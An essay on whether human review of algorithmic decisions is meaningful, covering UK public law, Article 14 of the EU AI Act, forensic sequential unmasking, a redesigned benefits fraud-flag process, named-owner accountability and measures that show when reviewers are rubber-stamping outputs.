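Two other rules of British public law apply when an official rubber-stamps an output or uses it for a new purpose. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, recalls a case in which a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. If the law gives a decision to one official, that official can't simply adopt someone else's, and Sales thinks the same problem could arise with software. He also says that an official who uses an output for a decision it was never meant to support may be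 taking an irrelevant consideration into account, which can make the decision unlawful. An officer who stopped a payment because of a match made for a mailing list would risk this. But the rule binds the officer, and the clerk may never hear about it.

Claimants may struggle to prove any of this. Sales explains that courts reviewing official decisions don't ordinarily hear witnesses or order the authority to hand over documents, relying instead on its duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. An authority that never recorded what its reviewer looked at may have little to tell the court, and courts are wary of reasons that officials supply afterwards. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is also studying the more basic question of when officials may use automated decision-making at all to carry out a particular statutory duty.

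### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act still applies to a high-risk system when a human is added, and it requires that the human be able to oversee the system. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

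The first three paragraphs of Article 14 require providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that deploys it to carry out.

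The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- stop the system safely.

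The first and third items are mostly about grounds. They would help an overseer who doesn't know how to interpret a score, but an overseer can understand a system's general limits and still lack the evidence in a particular case. The last two are about control, but an employer can still discourage overseers from using these powers.

The item on automation bias calls for awareness of the bias. This is a modest goal, because Skitka's students made fewer of the errors after hearing them explained, but still made some.

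Sterz and colleagues note that some items are much more abstract than others, and that not every high-risk system will need all of them. In a dispute, a court would have to judge whether the oversight was effective as a whole. Another article requires the deploying organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to do this or who the person should be.

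The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

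The second person adds little if the software has found a lookalike, because both people will see the resemblance. The paragraph also sets the same procedure for every action, so neither person has to know whether the police want a lead or grounds for an arrest. A separate rule in the Act deals with the arrest more directly, by forbidding police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded footage.

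Whether the Act covers a system can depend on its declared purpose. Software meant to help decide who keeps a benefit is normally high-risk. But the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble gives the example of finding duplicates among a large number of applications. A provider might describe record-matching software that way. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. Still, the clerk's software could start as a way to tidy records, and only later could its output become a reason to stop payments. The Act also doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could use something like Lavender without following Article 14.

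### Must the reviewer know the use?

None of these rules expressly requires the reviewer to know what will happen to the output. The table shows what the reviewer (or, for Tameside, the public authority) is expected to know under each rule.

| Rule | Purpose | Grounds | Downstream use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | Not mentioned | All relevant information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
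| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft | Not mentioned | The system's logic and the data behind the decision | Perhaps, as one of the "risks" | Not mentioned |
| Tameside duty | The question the law requires the authority to answer | Enough to satisfy a reasonable authority | Known, since the authority is the user | Perhaps, as evidence of reliability |
| AI Act Article 14 | Indirectly, through the system's intended purpose | Enough to interpret the output | Not mentioned | Only as "unexpected performance" |

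A lawyer could still argue that Article 14 implies a duty to tell overseers how the output will be used. Under the article, oversight should reduce risks to people's rights, and overseers must be able to disregard an output in a particular situation. They can't sensibly decide when to do that without knowing how much harm a mistake would cause. The argument is reasonable, but the list in the fourth paragraph concerns the system and its output. A provider that sells to hundreds of organisations can't know what each will do with the results, so the information would have to come from the organisation that deploys the system.

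The AI Act requires public bodies and certain other organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the process in which they will use the system, who might suffer harm, and how human oversight will work, but this duty does not require them to show the assessment to the reviewer. Under some professional rules, the reviewer is more likely in practice to know how the work will be used. For example, an engineer who has supervised the design of a floor will normally know what the building is for.

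### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Green thinks requirements for human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. Of the 41 policies he studied, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required human input to be meaningful. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. Reviewers tend to accept bad recommendations and override good ones, and letting them overrule the machine doesn't change that.

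The second part of his argument is that a promise of human oversight lends legitimacy to a system that nobody would trust to work alone, which makes the system easier to adopt and moves the blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. He had also said that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives deserved criticism, but they had not chosen to buy the software.

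Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the program's scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change some sentences, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's worry about errors.

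Green's summary makes his evidence against human reviewers sound more decisive than it is. He acknowledges the success of the call screeners in Allegheny County, and the two later trials in child welfare also favour informed reviewers. Many of the studies he cites tested whether people could judge an algorithm's predictions, or whether explaining the algorithm helped, which it often didn't. These studies are weak evidence about reviewers who know facts about a case that the software lacks, as the screeners did.

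Another reply is that human reviewers do more than correct a system's predictions. Sales wants them to act as "safety-valves" for people whose circumstances the software was not built to consider, and sees value in having a fellow human being listen. A study that scores reviewers against a known right answer can't measure this work. But a reviewer who never meets the claimant and doesn't know that a payment is at stake can't do it, so this reply defends only some kinds of human review.

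Green would keep the humans, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This puts the burden on people who know the system's purpose and can change its design. The process would also have been a good time for the agency to ask what the clerk's screen should show. Public approval could become a formality too, especially if few people read the agency's report. Approval for one use doesn't justify another, so the agency would need new approval before using a match made for a mailing list to stop anyone's payment.

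## What to tell reviewers, what to withhold, and what else to change

Reviewers who fail because they lack context may need more of it, but some context makes reviewers worse. A forensic examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed, for example, may see a match that isn't there. Many forensic scientists therefore recommend controlling the order in which an examiner learns the facts of a case.

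### How case details sway examiners

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used this well-known mistake in a small experiment, published in 2006. A colleague gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in ordinary casework about five years earlier. The colleague said the pair came from the Mayfield case, but asked the examiner to ignore that and judge the prints alone. One examiner stood by the match, three decided that the prints came from different people, and one could no longer tell.

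A study of five examiners with no comparison group can't show how often this happens. In a 2019 review, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found 29 studies of bias in forensic work. Details about the suspect or the crime affected analysts' conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested for this effect. Knowing about an earlier decision affected conclusions in all 4 studies that tested for it.

Telling an examiner a true and relevant detail can still do damage. Suppose a jury starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a guilty suspect is five times as likely as an innocent one to confess and ten times as likely to match the print. Together, the confession and the match raise the odds of guilt to 50 to 1, or 98 percent. But if the examiner declared a match only because of the confession, the match adds nothing, and the odds should be 5 to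 1, or 83 percent. A jury that arrives at 98 percent has counted the confession twice and has no way of knowing it.

Sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for DNA analysis. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the interpretation before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. Otherwise the analyst might decide that a faint signal is real because the suspect's profile has one in the same place. In 2015 Dror and colleagues described a broader version, linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner always works from the trace to the suspect. The examiner may later revise the first finding, within limits, but must document the change.

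Fraud teams can similarly mix files selected by software with files chosen at random, without telling officials which are which. An official who knows that software flagged a file may read an ordinary late payslip as a sign of fraud. But secrecy about the selection can also prevent valid objections, as when it hid the Dutch childcare model's use of citizenship from the officials best placed to object.

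### A rule for what to withhold

These cases suggest that an organisation should withhold information that would bias the reviewer's finding until the reviewer has recorded it, but disclose from the start information that determines the standard of proof and the consequences. For example, someone reviewing a face match should know at the start whether police will use it as a lead or as grounds for an arrest, but shouldn't learn until after recording a finding that the matched person has a criminal record or that the software ranked them first.

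A rough test for whether to withhold a fact from reviewers is whether it differs from file to file. "A match in this queue can stop a payment" is true of every file in the queue, so it can't make one claimant look guiltier than another. The reason to tell reviewers is that it may make them more cautious about every file. "This claimant has been investigated before" is true of only some files, so it can make those claimants look guiltier than the rest.

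The test is rough, because birth dates also differ from file to file and the matching clerk can't work without them. Whether to give reviewers facts like these depends on whether they need them for their own task. The screener in Allegheny County needed to know that the father was in jail because she had to judge whether the child was safe, but someone comparing two fingerprints wouldn't need to know that.

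Knowing the consequences can also distort a reviewer's finding. A reviewer who hates stopping payments may start to see nonexistent differences between two records. This is a drawback of disclosure, but an organisation can detect it if reviewers record a probability separately from their decision. If the probabilities fall when the consequences become harsher, although the files are much the same, the stakes are influencing what the reviewers see.

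Somebody else has to see whatever the reviewer can't. Some forensic laboratories have a case manager who reads the whole file and decides what information the examiner gets and when. The Dutch agency had nobody in that position who asked whether citizenship belonged in the model.

### What each remedy changes and costs

The evidence for most remedies is thin. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They found that researchers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Researchers also argue for most mechanisms instead of measuring their effects. Some of the better evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as airport security.

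An organisation can attach a stated purpose and a list of permitted uses to each output. British police intelligence reports carry a similar handling code, which tells recipients whether there are conditions on sharing them. The clerk's match might be labelled "made to correct addresses, not to be used to stop a payment". Labelling each file takes almost no effort, but someone has to decide on the uses in advance and arrange a new check when those uses change. Labels alone are weak, since American police departments made arrests on face matches that their own policies called leads. A payment system that rejected any match without the right label would be safer.

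Access to the underlying evidence lets reviewers see more errors. It is the best supported of these remedies, both by the call screeners who corrected faulty scores and by most of the radiology studies. But reviewers need time to read the evidence, and claimants lose privacy because more people see more of their lives.

Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the machine's answer has produced mixed results, and it didn't help in the heart-sound trial. In a 2022 study, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give their judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. So the procedure seems to reduce reliance in general, which helps only if the machine is poor or if someone resolves the disagreements later. It is more clearly useful for accountability, because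 a forum can see what the reviewer thought unaided.

Planted errors are false outputs that a manager slips into the queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports do this with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Planting may also improve detection, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. The drawbacks are the time spent on fake files, the risk that one of them reaches a real claimant, and resentment if managers use the results mainly to punish.

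A minimum review time is easy to enforce but expensive to staff. Spending three minutes on each of Jeffrey Stephan's 400 documents a day would take 20 hours, so GMAC would have needed three people to do his job. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people with more time were less inclined to stick with a machine's wrong suggestion. But if the screen shows reviewers nothing useful, they will just wait for the timer to run out before they click.

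Reports of outcomes let reviewers check their own calibration, but the reports need to cover a sample of cleared cases too. Feedback improved performance on average in the 607 results that Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined in 1996, but it made performance worse in more than a third of them. In benefit cases, feedback may also arrive months late, after an appeal.

Finally, an organisation can give reviewers a protected right to ask what an output is for, to refuse to approve it, and to take the matter to someone more senior. Pharmacists have had a version of this right for decades, although the allegations against Walgreens suggest how an employer can undermine it. Using the right delays work and takes up the time of somebody who knows the answers. The right means little if each refusal counts against the reviewer's daily total. If the log contains a reviewer's question, the organisation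 can also no longer say that nobody raised the problem.

### A fraud flag from start to finish

Suppose the benefits agency's software compares claims with payroll records and flags claimants who may have an undeclared job. Under the old process, a reviewer saw the word "match" and a score, clicked "confirm", and the payment stopped overnight. The agency now separates the decision to ask the claimant about the job from the decision to stop the payment, where one click had combined them. It also names one official as the owner of the whole system.

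| Step | What the screen shows | What the agency logs | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening the queue | What a referral leads to, and how sure to be before making one | The version of these instructions | The owner |
| 2. Reading the file | The claim and the payroll record, with the source and date of each, but no score | Which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | The data team for the records, the reviewer for reading them |
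| 3. First finding | "How likely is it that these records belong to the same person?" | A probability and a short reason, which the reviewer can't delete | The reviewer |
| 4. Unmasking | The software's score and reasons, or a note that it did not flag the file | Any change of mind, with the reason | The reviewer for the change, the owner for the score |
| 5. Decision | Refer, clear, ask for more, or escalate | The choice, and any question with its answer | The reviewer, or the supervisor after an escalation |
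| 6. Contact | For the officer: the finding, the probability and what nobody has checked | The claimant's explanation and the officer's decision | The officer |
| 7. Outcome | For the reviewer: what happened, including any appeal | The result, linked to the first finding | The owner |

The owner has to set two thresholds, one for referring a match and one for stopping a payment. If asking an honest claimant for documents is a loss of 1 and missing an undeclared job is a loss of 4, the reviewer should refer any match that is more than 20 percent likely to be an undeclared job. If wrongly stopping a payment is a loss of 19 and wrongly continuing one is a loss of 1, the officer needs to be 95 percent sure that stopping the payment is right.

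In one file, the names and birth dates agree, but the addresses are 300 kilometres apart. The reviewer writes "40 percent, addresses differ". The next screen shows that the software gave a high score, partly because the claimant had recently changed bank accounts. That isn't evidence about whether these are two people, so the reviewer keeps the estimate at 40 percent and refers the file because it is above the 20 percent threshold.

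The officer sees the 40 percent, the reason for doubt and a note that nobody has contacted the employer. The payment system won't accept a stop at 40 percent, so the officer telephones the claimant and finds that their tax number differs from the one on the payroll record. The claimant keeps the money. The reviewer learns the result the same week, and the agency marks the two records as belonging to different people so that the software doesn't match them again next month.

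If the same file had ended badly, a forum would know whom to question. A wrong address in the payroll record is the data team's mistake. A reviewer who never opened the address page would have to explain why, and if the page wasn't available, the owner would have to explain its absence.

The agency mixes in some files that the software did not flag and some planted files. The reviewer learns about the unflagged files at step 4 and the planted ones only after step 5. Including unflagged files means checking people whom nobody suspects, but the check is light as long as a reviewer clears most of these files at a desk. Without it, the agency can't estimate how much fraud the software misses.

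With 2,000 flags a month, going from ten seconds a file to five minutes raises review time from under 6 hours a month to 167, or about one full-time reviewer. With 50,000 flags a month, the agency would need 26 reviewers. No one has tested this combination of steps. A sensible agency would first assign files at random to the old screen or the new one and compare the mistakes reviewers make.

### A named owner instead of a reviewer

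An agency that can't pay for 26 reviewers could stop pretending to review every file and openly automate the step. It would make a named person accountable for the whole system, test the system before use and audit a sample of the results.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out an arrangement of this kind for software security. An operator approves single actions, a supervisor sets limits and watches for trouble, and an accountable owner decides what the system is supposed to do, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results, including those nobody approved individually. Ghanem writes that an operator without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". Ghanem would let machines act alone where people can undo a mistake quickly and an independent check exists, and considers reversibility the most important criterion.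 By that criterion, a machine could send a letter asking for documents on its own but could not launch a missile strike.

Auditing a sample can be a better use of time than briefly reviewing every file. Reviewing 300,000 files for ten seconds each takes 833 hours. In the same time, auditors could spend 20 minutes on each of 2,500 files. If 4 percent of outputs are wrong, a random sample of that size would let auditors estimate the error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, and they would have time to find out why the errors occur. But they would correct only about 100 of the roughly 12,000 mistakes. The other 11,900 or so people benefit only if the owner traces the errors to a cause, fixes it and goes back over the old cases.

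Testing beforehand also has to measure more than accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one language model sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy against human coders was between 68.2 and 70.3 percent for every set-up, yet 24.3 percent of the questions got different labels from different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label, so a second copy of the model would have been a poor check on the first.

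Yorke also applied a rule that sent any output scoring below 0.99 to a human. The share sent ranged from 0.9 to 41 percent, depending on the set-up. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, and in some set-ups the program read the score before the model had reached its answer, which may explain much of the spread. Even so, a technician who changes a prompt could accidentally empty the reviewers' queue. Each reviewer would just see fewer files, so only someone responsible for the whole system is likely to notice.

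### What bank regulators said in 2026

Financial regulators have moved some way towards this view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, think overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. In a June speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said it was probably unrealistic to expect a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes her as adding that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". Seers (2026) reports that Breeden also discussed "kill switches" that could halt trading across a market, and cited a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used AI agents.

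One reason is the speed of AI progress. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. Banks have made a related argument. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants thought it was no longer feasible to trace how complex models turn inputs into outputs, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on results. They may be right, but firms would also save money on reviewers.

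Other regulators still want people involved. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that American supervisors emphasise human oversight and kill switches. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes a warning that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", meaning someone who watches the process and can step in.

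The FSB's proposals combine the two. It published 12 draft practices in June, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) says they stress the pivotal role of the board and senior management. FSB (2026) describes them as a toolkit, not an international standard, so no bank has to adopt them. Andrew Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* warns that human oversight may be "nominal rather than evidential" and asks that firms preserve the basis of each review they rely on. Steps 2 and 3 of the redesigned fraud check would preserve that basis.

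Breeden was talking about agents that pay and trade, often faster than anyone could follow. Those remarks don't imply that a bank may refuse someone a mortgage without a person looking at the application.

### Can an owner answer for a system?

Britain already has named owners in banking. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had been responsible for managing the project's supplier, and had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank challenged them enough.

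The case supports both sides. Abarca answered for the failure of a system he had not personally coded or approved line by line, as a named owner is supposed to. But he had also accepted someone else's word, much as GMAC's signers did. An owner who reads a two-page summary of a system every quarter can know as little about it as the clerk does.

It is also unclear what an owner must do to satisfy a regulator when the system is an AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a committee of British MPs asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Rundle (2026) complained in November, in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, that the authority's latest findings on AI did little to clarify what it expects.

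The best argument for keeping reviewers is that they may catch mistakes in unusual cases. An audit finds common errors, but a claimant whose situation occurs once in 50,000 files will probably never be in the sample. An organisation that removes its reviewers therefore needs an appeal process that quickly reaches an informed person and keeps the claimant's payment going in the meantime. European law also supports this, since claimants regain the right to human review once the agency admits that the decision is automated. That admission also addresses part of Green's concern about token oversight, because the system must then be judged on its own record.

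For many files, then, ending nominal review would protect people better than keeping it. But it is a poor choice where mistakes are hard to reverse or where the people affected are unlikely to appeal, as Cigna's patients were.

### Measures that can expose a rubber stamp

An organisation that keeps its reviewers can check whether they are really reviewing. The most direct way is to plant errors, because the manager then knows which outputs are false. But a small test is imprecise, since a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate between about 58 and 92 percent. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors.

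A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier than real ones. Ghanem gives a formula for this, based on older work about independently written programs:

chance that an error escapes = machine's error rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the machine and the reviewer tend to err on the same files. In the following invented example, half the files are easy and half are hard.

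| | Easy files | Hard files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is wrong | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses an error that is there | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Machine is wrong and reviewer misses it | 0.08% | 6.48% | 3.28% |

If the manager plants errors evenly across the files, the reviewer misses 20 percent of them. Multiplying that by the machine's average error rate suggests that 2 percent of all outputs will be wrong and get through, but the true figure is 3.28 percent. The reviewer misses almost a third of the machine's own errors because most of them are in the hard files. Ghanem suggests dividing the miss rate on the machine's errors by the miss rate on planted ones. This ratio is 1.64 here and would be 1 if the machine and reviewer failed independently. Calculating it requires a set of real machine errors found by other means.

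The override rate is easier to measure, since every system records how often reviewers disagree with it. If the machine's error rate is known, the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. For example, if 10 percent of outputs are wrong and a reviewer overrides 2 percent, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is right. A very low rate can therefore reveal that a reviewer is approving outputs without checking them, but a high rate doesn't show that the reviewer is catching errors, because they may be overriding the wrong files.

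The comparison also depends on an accurate error rate. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main one's measured accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79 percent, although no label had changed. Suppose a supplier tested its product that way and reported an error rate of 21 percent when the real figure was 30.4. A reviewer who overrode 20 percent of outputs could then seem to catch as many as 95 percent of the errors, when they could catch at most 66 percent.

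Time per case can show that a proper review was impossible, as with the busiest doctor at Cigna, but not that one took place, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A short time doesn't always mean a poor review either, since experienced reviewers are often quick for good reasons. The spread of a reviewer's times is more informative than the average. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or forty, probably isn't reading the long ones. But once reviewers know that managers look at the spread, they can vary how long they keep each file open.

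Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and none of these three measures tests that directly. An agency could test it by letting a random share of outputs skip review and comparing what happens to the people concerned. If the results are the same, the review was nominal, however long it took. Skipping review would be acceptable for letters asking for documents. For stopped payments, the agency would instead have to give a random share of files a much more thorough review and count how many decisions change.
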